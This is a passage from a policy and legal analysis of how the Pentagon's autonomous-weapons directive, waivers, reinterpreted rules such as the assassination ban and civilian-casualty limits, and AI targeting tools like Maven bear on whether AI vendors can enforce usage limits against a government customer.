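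In December 2025 Congress also required the Pentagon to report each waiver to the defence committees. The requirement, set out in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, is a new section 130g in title 10 of the US Code, the part that governs the armed forces. The Secretary must notify the committees in writing within 30 days after the Pentagon issues a waiver. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, the weapon or technology it covers and how long the Pentagon expects the waiver to last. It must be unclassified, but the Secretary can put details in a classified annex.

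Congress wrote the duty to cover any successor to the directive, so the Pentagon can't avoid it by reissuing the policy under a new number. The duty has no end date, but the annual reports stop after 2029.

But the committees receive the notice after the decision, and section 1061 gives them no power to block a waiver. To oppose one, they would have to use hearings, funding or new legislation. The Pentagon could use the weapon in combat before the committees heard about the waiver.

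Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that the Pentagon does not have to send an update when a waiver outlasts its expected duration, or report regularly on one with no end date. Suppose the Deputy Secretary grants a six-month waiver on 1 March 2027. The Pentagon must notify the committees by 31 March, and the waiver should appear in that year's annual report. If it is still in force at the end of 2028, the next annual report may leave it out, because each report covers only the period since the last one. Basumallik et al. propose requiring notice of extensions and regular updates on open-ended waivers, which would close this gap with little extra work.

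The section also applies only to waivers "under" the directive. If the Barrier Removal Board set aside a testing rule using its own authority, the Pentagon could argue that it had issued no such waiver and did not have to notify Congress. A decision that a weapon is exempt does not trigger notice either.

### Whether targeting software is a weapon

Language models may fall outside the directive altogether, because it does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". It also excludes cyber capabilities, mines and unarmed vehicles. A surveillance drone that finds a tank and sends its location to an artillery unit is therefore outside the policy. Software that decides which of 200 tanks goes at the top of a commander's list is probably outside it too.

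The directive does not cover AI that helps people choose targets from outside the weapon, such as Palantir's Maven Smart System, which US forces have used in the Iran war. The 2023 text does have specific testing rules for AI inside weapons, so NOTUS's report that the directive does not cover the use or testing of AI is too broad.

Whether the directive covers a system like Maven is open to argument. The directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of a weapon system, which has long included the related equipment, services and personnel a weapon needs to operate. Someone could call Maven related equipment, but it serves many weapons and is not part of any one of them. The directive also treats "cuing potential targets to operators" as something a semi-autonomous weapon might do. So its testing rules apply when a missile's own software suggests targets, but may not apply when a separate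 program suggests the same targets for the same missile.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for removing this distinction. Its authors, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, start from the directive's own test of whether a system can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That test concerns what a system does, whatever it is made of. They argue that software commanding a force of drones will soon be able to pass it, so the definition should cover such software as well as the drones. Otherwise the directive would regulate a drone but not the system that decided what it should attack.

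They want the US military to adopt autonomy faster, and point to Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions and a software system called Delta coordinates them. They argue that for a force that fights this way, the coordinating software is the warfighting system.

Senior review is meant for autonomous weapons, but a weapon might avoid it if its parts are classified separately. Imagine a program that chooses a truck from a video feed and sends its position to a drone, which flies there and destroys the truck. Together, the program and the drone form an autonomous weapon, since no person selected the truck. But the drone's developer could call the drone semi-autonomous because it attacks only the targets it receives, on the assumption that a person will choose them. The program's developer could say that the program is not a weapon.

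One objection to the proposal is its breadth. Bondar and Mande write that it would cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which goes well beyond their own definition and could include a program that translates intercepted messages or schedules fuel deliveries. Software also changes much more often than missiles. If every substantial update to Maven needed three senior signatures before development and three before release, officials would either delay useful corrections or approve them without much scrutiny.

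Maven may not meet the proposed definition. Military leaders say people still make the decisions about force, and CSIS describes Maven as an intelligence and targeting tool that was not built to direct thousands of drones in real time. Even if the Pentagon classified it as part of a weapon system, it would probably count as semi-autonomous and so be exempt from senior review.

Opponents can also point to the 2026 defence act as a check on such software. It requires the Pentagon to create a common framework for assessing its AI models by June 2027, and to assess its major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues explain that a major system is one with at least 500 users a year inside the department, which probably includes Maven. But Congress set no minimum performance standard, and the assessments will come long after the software's use in Iran.

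The argument for a narrower version of the CSIS proposal seems stronger. The directive could apply its human judgment and testing rules to software that recommends targets, and reserve senior review for software that can start an attack without a person's approval. The directive already divides weapons in roughly this way. The change would require testing of Maven's recommendations without sending every update to three senior officials, and would stop developers from avoiding review by splitting an autonomous weapon in two.

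### What a vendor would learn, and when

A company that builds a whole weapon would probably know about a waiver, because without one it would have to help prepare the evidence for senior review. A company whose language model runs inside another contractor's product might not find out, because Section 1061 requires notice only to the committees. It would depend on a member of Congress, a journalist or someone at the Pentagon to tell it, which could happen within weeks of the waiver or not at all.

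The published clauses of OpenAI's contract don't require the Pentagon to tell the company about waivers, although the redacted "System Oversight" section might. A vendor could ask to be notified on the same day as Congress, with any classified details going to employees who have security clearances. The Pentagon would have to write the notice for Congress anyway, so this would add little work.

Neither notice nor a static reference to the 2023 directive would give the vendor a right to object. The directive contains the waiver clause and the four exemptions, so a contract that incorporated the 2023 version would include them too. To avoid this, the contract would have to say that its limits apply regardless of any waiver or exemption.

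Exemptions are harder for a vendor to discover because the only required record stays inside the Pentagon. For targeting software there may be no record, since no official has to decide that the directive does not apply.

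## When the words stay and their meaning changes

The Pentagon must notify Congress when the Deputy Secretary waives senior review. But if officials reinterpret a rule without changing its text, outsiders may have no evidence of the change.

Freezing the text in a contract does not stop its meaning from changing. A static reference settles which version of a rule applies, but someone still has to decide what the words require in a particular case. Tillipman reads OpenAI's published terms as leaving that decision to the government. The more a rule relies on words such as "appropriate" or "feasible", the more that decision matters.

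### What "appropriate" human judgment requires

Human Rights Watch complained that neither version of the autonomy directive makes clear what level of human judgment is "appropriate" or who determines it.

The strictest reading requires a person to approve each strike. Some officials talk as if this were the rule. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* quotes a Pentagon official who cited the directive to claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". A looser reading requires only that someone watch the weapon and be able to stop it. On the loosest reading, a commander exercises judgment once, by deciding to send the weapon to a certain place for a certain time against a certain kind of target.

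The loosest reading fits the text best, because the directive allows autonomous weapons. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) notes that the Pentagon has promised a human in the loop only for nuclear weapons. But officials could adopt any of the three readings of the directive without changing a word of it. A drone that hunts military vehicles along a road for two hours with nobody watching would satisfy only the third.

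DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that the Pentagon should stop asking whether a human is in the loop and ask instead how and to what extent people keep control of a process. This is also a fair criticism of the strict reading, because an officer who approves 200 targets in an hour is in the loop but may have less control than one who sets narrow limits for a single drone and then leaves it alone.

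American allies have not solved the problem. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, sets out the main formulas.

| Who uses it | Formula | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | 2012, kept in 2023 |
| United Kingdom | "Appropriate human oversight", within a wider policy of "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" | November 2024 for the first phrase |
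| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | 2021, revised 2024 |
| 42 states at UN talks | "Meaningful human control" | September 2025 |
| Australia | No operational standard yet, only general principles | March 2026 |

The British, American and NATO formulas all depend on the word "appropriate", and the armed forces that use them decide what it means. Even the British version of "meaningful human control" is qualified as "context-appropriate". A vendor that copied an ally's wording into its contract would therefore face much the same uncertainty.

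In practice, the software can determine which standard applies before any lawyer does. According to The Cove, Australian commanders who deploy with partners work to whichever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool. Its article imagines a commander who receives a recommendation from a partner's AI and has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, while the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The commander asks, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?", and no published Australian doctrine contains the answer.

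### The assassination ban and targeted killing

The US ban on assassination is probably the best-documented case of a text that stayed the same while its meaning narrowed. In the mid-1970s a Senate committee under Frank Church exposed CIA plots against foreign leaders such as Fidel Castro and recommended a law against assassination. President Ford's administration headed off the law with an executive order, according to Just Security's *Khamenei’s Killing and the Perilous Death of the Assassination Ban*.

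Ford's 1976 order prohibited "political assassination". President Carter dropped "political" in 1978, and President Reagan kept the broader wording in Executive Order 12333 in December 1981. Since then, nobody working for the US government may "engage in, or conspire to engage in, assassination". A second provision bars indirect participation. Usher (2026) points out in *Killing Khamenei* that none of the three orders defines "assassination".

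The first big test came on 15 April 1986, when US aircraft bombed Libya after an attack on American soldiers in Berlin. The targets included the compound where Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, lived. Officials argued that acts of self-defence were not assassination, and that they had aimed at a command centre, not at Qaddafi. They had also prepared a statement to use if he died, which described his death as a stroke of luck.

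Hays Parks, an Army lawyer, strengthened the narrower reading in a memorandum of November 1989. He argued that a government commits assassination if it kills a foreign official in peacetime, but that a combatant in an armed conflict is a lawful target even when asleep. Usher describes the memo as part of the legal basis for the 1986 strike, but Parks wrote it three years later, so it can only have justified that strike after the fact.

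The memo's core is sensible. In 1943, American pilots shot down the plane carrying Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, and few people would call that assassination. But each later administration could decide what counted as self-defence or armed conflict. In the 1991 Gulf War, US forces bombed places where Saddam Hussein might have been. Brent Scowcroft, then national security adviser, later conceded in an interview quoted by Michigan Public (2026) that this amounted to trying to kill Saddam.

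After the attacks of September 2001 the exception became a programme. The Director of National Intelligence reported in July 2016 that the United States had carried out 473 strikes outside active war zones between January 2009 and the end of 2015, killing between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 non-combatants. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, had said in a 2010 speech that precise strikes on enemy leaders in self-defence or armed conflict were not unlawful and therefore not assassination. The law the Church committee proposed would have covered leaders of organised non-state groups as well as foreign officials, so the committee might well have seen some of these killings differently.

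In January 2020 a US strike killed an Iranian general, Qassem Soleimani. On 28 February 2026, in the opening attack of the Iran war, Israeli aircraft killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, reportedly with US intelligence on his location. Usher, a former CIA officer, thinks this went beyond anything Parks's memo could justify. Khamenei was Iran's head of state, not a field commander, and the laws of war would have to justify a strike that itself started the war.

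Just Security also published the opposing view that, once an international armed conflict has begun, the law of war determines whether a killing is lawful, even if it is called an "assassination". This is persuasive for a strike in the third week of a war but less so for one in its first minutes. The ban remains in force, and according to Usher, the US government has offered no legal theory for its part in the strike.

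### How many civilian deaths a strike may risk

The law of war forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, but it gives no number for what counts as excessive. Geoffrey Corn, a former military lawyer, says in BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* that no table exists in which "a tank is worth two civilian casualties".

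Armed forces fill the gap with their own numbers. The United States used the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, which set how many civilian deaths a commander could risk before a more senior official had to approve the strike. The cutoff determined only who approved a strike, so a strike below it could still be unlawful. The figures that leaked while the cutoff was in use varied widely, and the 2018 targeting doctrine no longer contains the term.

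During the campaign against Islamic State, the coalition's cutoff for civilian casualties was zero in March 2015. Starting that autumn, the Pentagon gave its commander in Iraq, Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, more authority to approve riskier strikes. By April 2016 he could approve strikes that risked up to ten civilian casualties in several areas, according to Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016).

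Israel made a faster change. In the New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, Kingsley (2024) reported that the military's leaders issued an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked. The order let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, even against the lowest-ranking fighters.

| Campaign | Civilian deaths a commander could risk | Source |
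| --- | --- | --- |
| US in Iraq, after the 2003 invasion | 30 | BuzzFeed News |
| US in Iraq, surge from 2007 | Up to 26 for some targets | Military Times |
| US in Afghanistan, surge of 2010 | 9, or as low as 1 | Military Times, BuzzFeed News |
| US against Islamic State, March 2015 | 0 | BuzzFeed News |
| US against Islamic State, April 2016 | Up to 10 in some areas | Military Times |
| Israel in Gaza, earlier wars | Often 0, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more | Kingsley |
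| Israel in Gaza, from 7 October 2023 | Up to 20 | Kingsley |

On 8 October a second Israeli order allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, and two days later the leadership removed that cap. Senior commanders knowingly approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders that would each endanger more than 100 people. The conflict monitor Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had documented in any comparable period anywhere.

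The American change seems to have had smaller effects, though the evidence is poor. i360Gov reported that a military spokesman, Colonel Steve Warren, said delegation had not caused more civilian casualties. Seven months later, CENTCOM's *November 9* (2016) acknowledged that 24 US strikes over the past year might have killed 64 civilians. Those official counts depended on which reports the military investigated and believed, so they provide little more than a minimum estimate of the toll.

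These changes were revisions of military orders, and an officer with both versions could compare them. But the law that the orders applied did not change, and both governments maintained that they were following it before and after. If a vendor's contract allowed any lawful use, the acceptable risk would have risen from none to ten, or from five to 20, under the same term.

The Israeli campaign also shows how loosely the word "verify" can be interpreted. The military said that officers always checked the information its automated systems produced about possible militants. At least eight officers told the Times that the amount of checking varied by unit. Some units would confirm a man as a militant only after overhearing him discuss his role in Hamas. Three officers said that for other units, a listing in a database called Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy.

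### Boats that became military targets

On 2 September 2025, US forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean and killed the 11 people aboard, whom the administration called drug smugglers. Until then, the United States had treated smuggling at sea as a crime, with the Coast Guard stopping boats and arresting their crews.

About a month after the first strike, the administration told Congress that Trump had determined the United States was in a "non-international armed conflict" with drug cartels, some of which he had designated as terrorist organisations. Under this classification the crews were "unlawful combatants". The label changes whether each strike is legal, because police may normally kill only to stop an immediate threat to life, whereas soldiers in an armed conflict may attack members of the enemy force on sight.

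By 1 December 2026, the US military's campaign against alleged drug boats had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels, according to CNN's count in *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026). Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026) reported that a strike on 5 December killed two more people and that the military gave no evidence that their boat carried drugs. *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) noted that doubts about the campaign's legality remain.

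The main legal objection is that an armed conflict requires an organised armed group and sustained fighting. Selling drugs can kill many people without being an armed attack. The administration replies that the cartels' trade has killed so many Americans that it amounts to an armed attack. Without an outside check on that argument, a president could treat almost any deadly crime organised from abroad as a war.

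The administration also reinterpreted the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which gives a president 60 days to end "hostilities" that Congress has not authorised. As that period ran out in November 2025, the Justice Department reportedly told lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities, because the boats could not realistically harm American forces. This reading would let the campaign continue without a vote in Congress, even though the administration was treating it as a war to justify killing the crews.

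An "any lawful use" clause would let the Pentagon use a vendor's model to find such a boat as long as the administration's classification stood. A fixed ban on autonomous weapons would not prevent this, because people decide on these strikes.

### A thousand targets in a day

In the Iran war, the Pentagon has relied heavily on the assurance that a human makes the final decision. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn statement that the military had used AI to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours, as Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) puts the total at 13,000 by the end of the first month.

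According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, users of Maven, the central tool, plan strikes by clicking and dragging items in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Stanley has said that people previously moved the information by hand through eight or nine separate systems.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that rate alone cannot show how carefully anyone reviewed the targets. If 50 people shared the work, each would have had about 72 minutes per target, and officers probably prepared many of the opening targets before the war. However, Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence, and that mistakes will follow.

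A fast campaign also uses up the targets that people have had time to check. In 2023, Israeli officers ran through much of their vetted list within days. In July 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Commanders who want to keep up the pace then need new targets and have less time to examine each one.

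The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" can cover all of this. Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." That can be true whether an officer reviews the evidence for an hour or a few seconds. The autonomy directive probably does not apply to Maven, so officials who repeat its standard are giving a public assurance rather than citing a rule that binds them.

### The school at Minab

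According to a UN fact-finding mission, two US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on the first day of the war. The mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* gives the same figures, based on a list of names, while Iranian state media reported at least 168 dead. Cooper has testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

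Most accounts agree that old information was a cause. US databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst had noticed changes there years before the strike, but the military missed the note and its systems did not share information, according to a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated alerts, built into the Pentagon's own software, to recheck outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

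People disagree much more about the part AI played. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources said Maven listed the school among its recommended targets, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Semafor's sources blamed humans, not AI. Semafor reported that reviewers with an outdated file would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones.

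These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because a program could have passed on a bad database entry and a person could have approved it without checking. It remains unclear whether that person would have checked more carefully if a colleague had made the recommendation.

Claude's role is even harder to establish. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets inside Maven on the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that the military used Claude extensively in Iran but not to draw up target lists. That source had an obvious interest in the answer, and no public document shows which account is right.

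Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded that even if the military had used Claude in the strike, this would not have crossed the company's red lines, because "a human made that final call, not Claude", as Amnesty International USA quotes him. By his reading, the fixed prohibition that Anthropic had fought the Pentagon over covers a model that decides alone but not one whose recommendation a hurried officer accepts.

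Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated data shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires. "Feasible" is also a flexible word. If checking a building takes an hour and a commander has decided to strike 1,000 targets in a day, the check may come to look infeasible, but only because of the pace the commander chose. Israel's military made a related argument when it said that conditions in Gaza affected its ability to take feasible precautions. If "feasible" is read this way, faster targeting software can weaken the duty to take precautions, even though the time it saves could have gone into more checking.

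Central Command tightened its procedures afterwards, though the directive's wording did not change. The command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the software, which can now flag inconsistent intelligence and help analysts judge whether civilians use a building, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Commanders also strengthened the checks on planned targets.

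### Who can correct a reading

The Office of Legal Counsel in the Justice Department is the executive branch's main interpreter of the law. Pentagon lawyers interpret the law of war for the armed forces, and the under secretary for policy issues guidance on the autonomy directive. All of them serve under the President, whose policies they interpret.

Courts have mostly declined to intervene. In 2010 the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and al-Qaeda figure in Yemen, sued to stop the government from killing his son. A federal judge dismissed the case, partly because he thought the question belonged to the political branches, and a drone strike killed al-Awlaki the next year. In 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington refused for similar reasons to review a strike in Yemen that relatives said had killed two innocent men. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed with the result but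 wrote separately that congressional oversight was "a joke". The assassination ban gives a plaintiff even less to rely on, because the order containing it creates no rights a court could enforce.

Congress has more power than the courts here, but it has to choose to use it. Lawmakers demanded the Minab findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Senate Armed Services Committee then voted to limit Hegseth's travel money until he releases the findings and full videos of the boat strikes. Representative Jason Crow asked again in October. By 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not published the findings. Without them, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how the officers interpreted "human judgment", let alone correct that interpretation.

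Congress sometimes supports a looser reading. After a failed coup against the Panamanian leader Manuel Noriega in 1989, the CIA's director worked with Congress to loosen the assassination ban. Under the new reading, American officials could help plotters who intended to use force, as long as they did not know of a specific plan to kill.

UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime. Publishing that conclusion may embarrass the Pentagon, but the investigators cannot make it change how it interprets its own rules.

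### The case for rereading a rule

Interpretation lets people adapt rules to circumstances, and a rule that nobody could reinterpret would often work badly. The level of human judgment that suits a ship's gun shooting down missiles would be reckless for a bomber over a city. People drafting a directive cannot list every case in advance, so they choose a word like "appropriate" and rely on trained people to apply it.

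More precise rules can also backfire. A former senior military official told BuzzFeed News that once a president announces that strikes will risk no civilians, enemy fighters will never travel without "a woman in the front seat and a child in the back". Michael Schmitt, a law of war scholar, warned that Israeli officers might mistake the daily cap of 500 endangered civilians for a quota to fill.

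Both armies had reasons to relax their limits. Islamic State held cities and made money from banks and oil, and Israel's leaders believed in October 2023 that the country might not survive. Reinterpreting rules can also make them stricter. In November 2023, Israel halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger in some strikes, and Pentagon lawyers have tightened their Law of War Manual several times.

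This defence is convincing only where someone can test the new reading. Parks's memo gave written reasons, and legal advisers from four other agencies signed off on it. Koh defended the same approach in public, so critics could answer him. The administration told Congress its theory for the boats only after the killing had begun, and it has offered none for Khamenei. Circumstances may justify a new reading in any of these cases, but officials cannot show that without stating the reading.

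Drafters can also leave less to interpretation by specifying what a person must do. A contract could forbid the customer from striking a building on a model's recommendation unless an analyst has confirmed the building's current use from imagery less than 30 days old. Lawyers would still argue about what "confirmed" means, but they would find it much harder to argue that a database entry several years out of date was enough.

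## Whether a vendor can enforce a limit against a government customer

A precisely worded limit still needs someone who can enforce it against the Pentagon. Suppose a contract requires any use of the vendor's model to follow the autonomy directive as it stood on 25 January 2023, even if the directive later changes. In 2027 the Secretary signs a new directive that drops senior review. A unit then fields an attack drone steered by the model, without any review or waiver. This clearly breaches the contract, with no dispute over what "appropriate" means.

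### Finding out, and whom to tell

A vendor may never learn how a military customer uses its model. Anthropic's lawsuit produced an unusually detailed account of this problem. Once Anthropic had supplied its models to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor (the company that holds the main contract), it could not read military users' prompts. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce technologically.

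OpenAI says it can see more than this, but a vendor in Anthropic's position would have to rely on a leak, a news report or an employee with a security clearance. Even asking questions carries a risk. In the memo that justified designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, Under Secretary Michael cited the company's questions about the use of Claude in the Maduro operation. He wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working, according to Bot Mutiny. He identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop that use of Claude, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

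Suppose a cleared engineer at the vendor sees classified records of the drone. Giving them to a newspaper could be a crime. The engineer could not discuss them with the company's lawyers or board unless those people had clearances and an official need to know. The engineer could go to the contracting officer who manages the contract for the Pentagon, the department's inspector general or, through secure channels, the congressional committees that oversee the department. Federal law forbids defence contractors to punish employees who report certain abuses in this way, but it does not protect the company if the report displeases the Pentagon.

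### A claim under an ordinary contract

Most federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook with standard clauses. The Contract Disputes Act of 1978 governs claims under these contracts. A vendor first sends a written claim to the contracting officer, who has 60 days to decide a large claim or name a date for a decision. A vendor that loses can appeal to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year, and either route can take years.

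While a dispute is unresolved, the vendor normally has to keep supplying the model. A serious breach by the government sometimes allows a contractor to stop work, but the Pentagon can use a stricter clause that requires work to continue even then, for instance when it considers performance vital to national security. If a vendor stops and a court later rules that it had no right to, the vendor is in breach, and the Pentagon can terminate the contract for default.

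Tillipman explains that the vendor's usual remedy is money. Damages compensate for a loss, but the vendor's loss is hard to identify, since the Pentagon has presumably paid for every query the drone sent. The vendor might argue that the Pentagon used the system in a way its licence did not cover and should pay what a wider licence would have cost.

A German company, Bitmanagement, made a similar argument after the US Navy copied its 3D graphics software onto hundreds of thousands of computers. It sued for copyright infringement in 2016 and eventually sought about $86 million. The Court of Federal Claims awarded $154,400 in 2022, largely because few people had actually used the software, and an appeals court upheld the award in January 2025. No court could have ordered the Navy to stop, because the statute that lets copyright owners sue the federal government provides only for compensation.

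A vendor can also ask the board or the court to declare what the contract means. This is probably the most useful remedy, because a ruling that the 2023 directive still applied could affect the Pentagon's later operations. But the vendor has to wait as long as any other claimant for a ruling, and judges can decline to issue one if they think damages would be enough. Courts do not generally order the federal government to perform a contract.

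The Pentagon can also end the contract. Standard clauses let the government terminate "for convenience", meaning whenever that serves its interests. It pays for the work done and some of the cost of winding down, but not the profit the vendor expected to earn later. Courts rarely object unless the government acted in bad faith. The vendor could still pursue a claim about the drone after the termination, but it would have lost the customer.

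Vendors do not ordinarily have a matching right to end the contract. Even if a vendor negotiated one, it might be of little use in wartime. Tillipman cites Washington Post reporting that, if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, he also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out.

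Secrecy could defeat the claim. In 1991, the Navy terminated its contract for the A-12 stealth aircraft. The manufacturers argued that the government had wrongly withheld what it knew about stealth technology, but the courts could not examine that defence without exposing military secrets. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Supreme Court left both sides where they had stood before they sued. The parties settled in 2014. A vendor that could prove what the drone did only with classified mission records might likewise get no relief.

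### Agreements outside the rulebook

Much of the reporting suggests that the AI companies' deals are "other transaction" agreements, a form Congress created partly to attract companies that avoid ordinary federal contracting. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was one. OpenAI has not said what kind of agreement it signed in February 2026.

The acquisition rulebook does not apply to these agreements, and according to the Pentagon's guide, neither does the Contract Disputes Act. Tillipman points out that a vendor therefore has only the termination rights, remedies and dispute procedures it negotiated, subject to federal law. If the agreement provides no forum for disputes, the vendor could try suing in the Court of Federal Claims, but judges have disagreed about how far that court's jurisdiction over other transactions extends.

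This freedom could help a vendor with bargaining power. Such a vendor could ask for prompt notice of certain uses, an arbitrator with a security clearance who must rule within days, or the right to suspend service after a proven breach. It could also ask for a fixed payment for each breach so that it would not have to prove a loss, although courts refuse to enforce a sum they consider a penalty. A vendor that negotiated over a few days, as OpenAI did, might get none of these.

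### Whether a promise to keep an old policy binds

The Pentagon might also argue that the government cannot sign away its power to change policy. The leading case on this question involved failed savings banks.

In the 1980s, hundreds of American savings and loan institutions were failing, and regulators encouraged healthier ones to take them over. The buyers took on debts that exceeded the value of the assets they acquired. In return, regulators let them count this shortfall as an asset called "supervisory goodwill", which helped them meet the legal minimum for capital. Congress sharply restricted the practice in 1989. That left some buyers with too little capital, and regulators seized them.

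In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), seven of the nine justices held that the government had to pay for breaking its promises. They rejected two defences that the Pentagon might use against a vendor:

- **Unmistakability.** Courts will not conclude that the government has given up a sovereign power unless the contract shows this in unmistakable terms. Four justices thought the rule did not apply, because the regulators had not promised that Congress would leave the law alone. They had promised to bear the cost if it changed. Three others applied the rule but found the promise clear enough, since it would have been worthless if the government could cancel it at will.
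- **Sovereign acts.** The government does not break a contract when a "public and general" act gets in the way of its performance. In an older case, a buyer of surplus army silk lost money because the federal railway administration had stopped freight shipments of silk. The buyer could not recover, because the embargo applied to everyone. In *Winstar*, the main opinion held that the 1989 law did not qualify, since a large part of its effect was to release the government from its own contracts.

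The vendor in the drone example has a fairly good answer to both defences. Under the express terms of its contract, the 2023 directive applies despite later changes, which is about as unmistakable as a promise can be. OpenAI's published weapons sentence, which has no date, would be much weaker. The new directive also does not prevent the Pentagon from keeping its promise, because it only drops a requirement and officials could still review weapons that use this vendor's model. The sovereign acts defence would be stronger if Congress ordered the military to disregard vendors' limits, but a law aimed at the government's own contracts could fail as a defence for the same reason the 1989 law did.

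A promise binds the government only if the official who made it had the authority to make it. A contracting officer can probably agree to limits on a product the Pentagon is buying, but a court might doubt that the same officer could limit the President's choices as commander in chief during a war.

*Winstar* also did not restore the old accounting rule. The plurality could treat the promise as an agreement about cost because the banks were seeking money. If the vendor asked a court to ground the drones, it would be seeking to block a use of military power, so the unmistakability rule would apply in full. A frozen policy is therefore likely to bind the Pentagon in the sense that breaking it could cost money. Glendale Federal, one of the *Winstar* banks, could document what the broken promise had cost it, but it still waited until 2004, 15 years after the law changed, for an appeals court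 to uphold its award of about $381 million.

### When Palantir holds the contract

Maven's users had access to Claude through an integrator, Palantir, so in such a case the vendor may have no contract with the Pentagon for the use it objects to. Tillipman notes that a separate commercial agreement between the vendor and the integrator may then govern how the military uses the model.

Suppose Palantir has promised Anthropic that nobody will use Claude in autonomous weapons, but has promised the Pentagon any lawful use. If a military unit then connects Claude to an autonomous weapon, Palantir has broken its promise to Anthropic, but the Pentagon has broken no promise because it never agreed to the limit. If Palantir cut the unit off, it would break its promise to the Pentagon. To avoid this conflict, Anthropic would need Palantir to write the same limit into its contract with the Pentagon,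 which the "any lawful use" policy discourages.

| | Ordinary federal contract | Other transaction | Supply through an integrator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who made the promise to the vendor | The Pentagon | The Pentagon | The integrator |
| Where a dispute starts | The contracting officer | Wherever the agreement provides | Wherever the private contract provides |
| Must the vendor keep supplying the model? | Usually | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the private contract |
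| What it can usually win | Money, or a ruling on what the contract means | Whatever it negotiated, within the law | Money from the integrator |

Only the prime contractor can bring a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. A subcontractor has to persuade the prime to bring one on its behalf, and Palantir would have little reason to accuse one of its biggest customers of misusing Maven. Anthropic could sue Palantir instead. Courts rarely order the government to stop doing something in a contract case, but they can order a private company to stop. Even so, a judge would hesitate to interrupt a system that troops were using in a war, and the government could intervene and argue that the case would expose military secrets.

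### What Anthropic's two lawsuits decided

Anthropic sued over the punishment it received for insisting on its limits, so its court cases do not test any of these remedies. Neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon had broken a limit. The cases matter for enforcement because a vendor that expects to lose its defence business will hesitate to file a claim.

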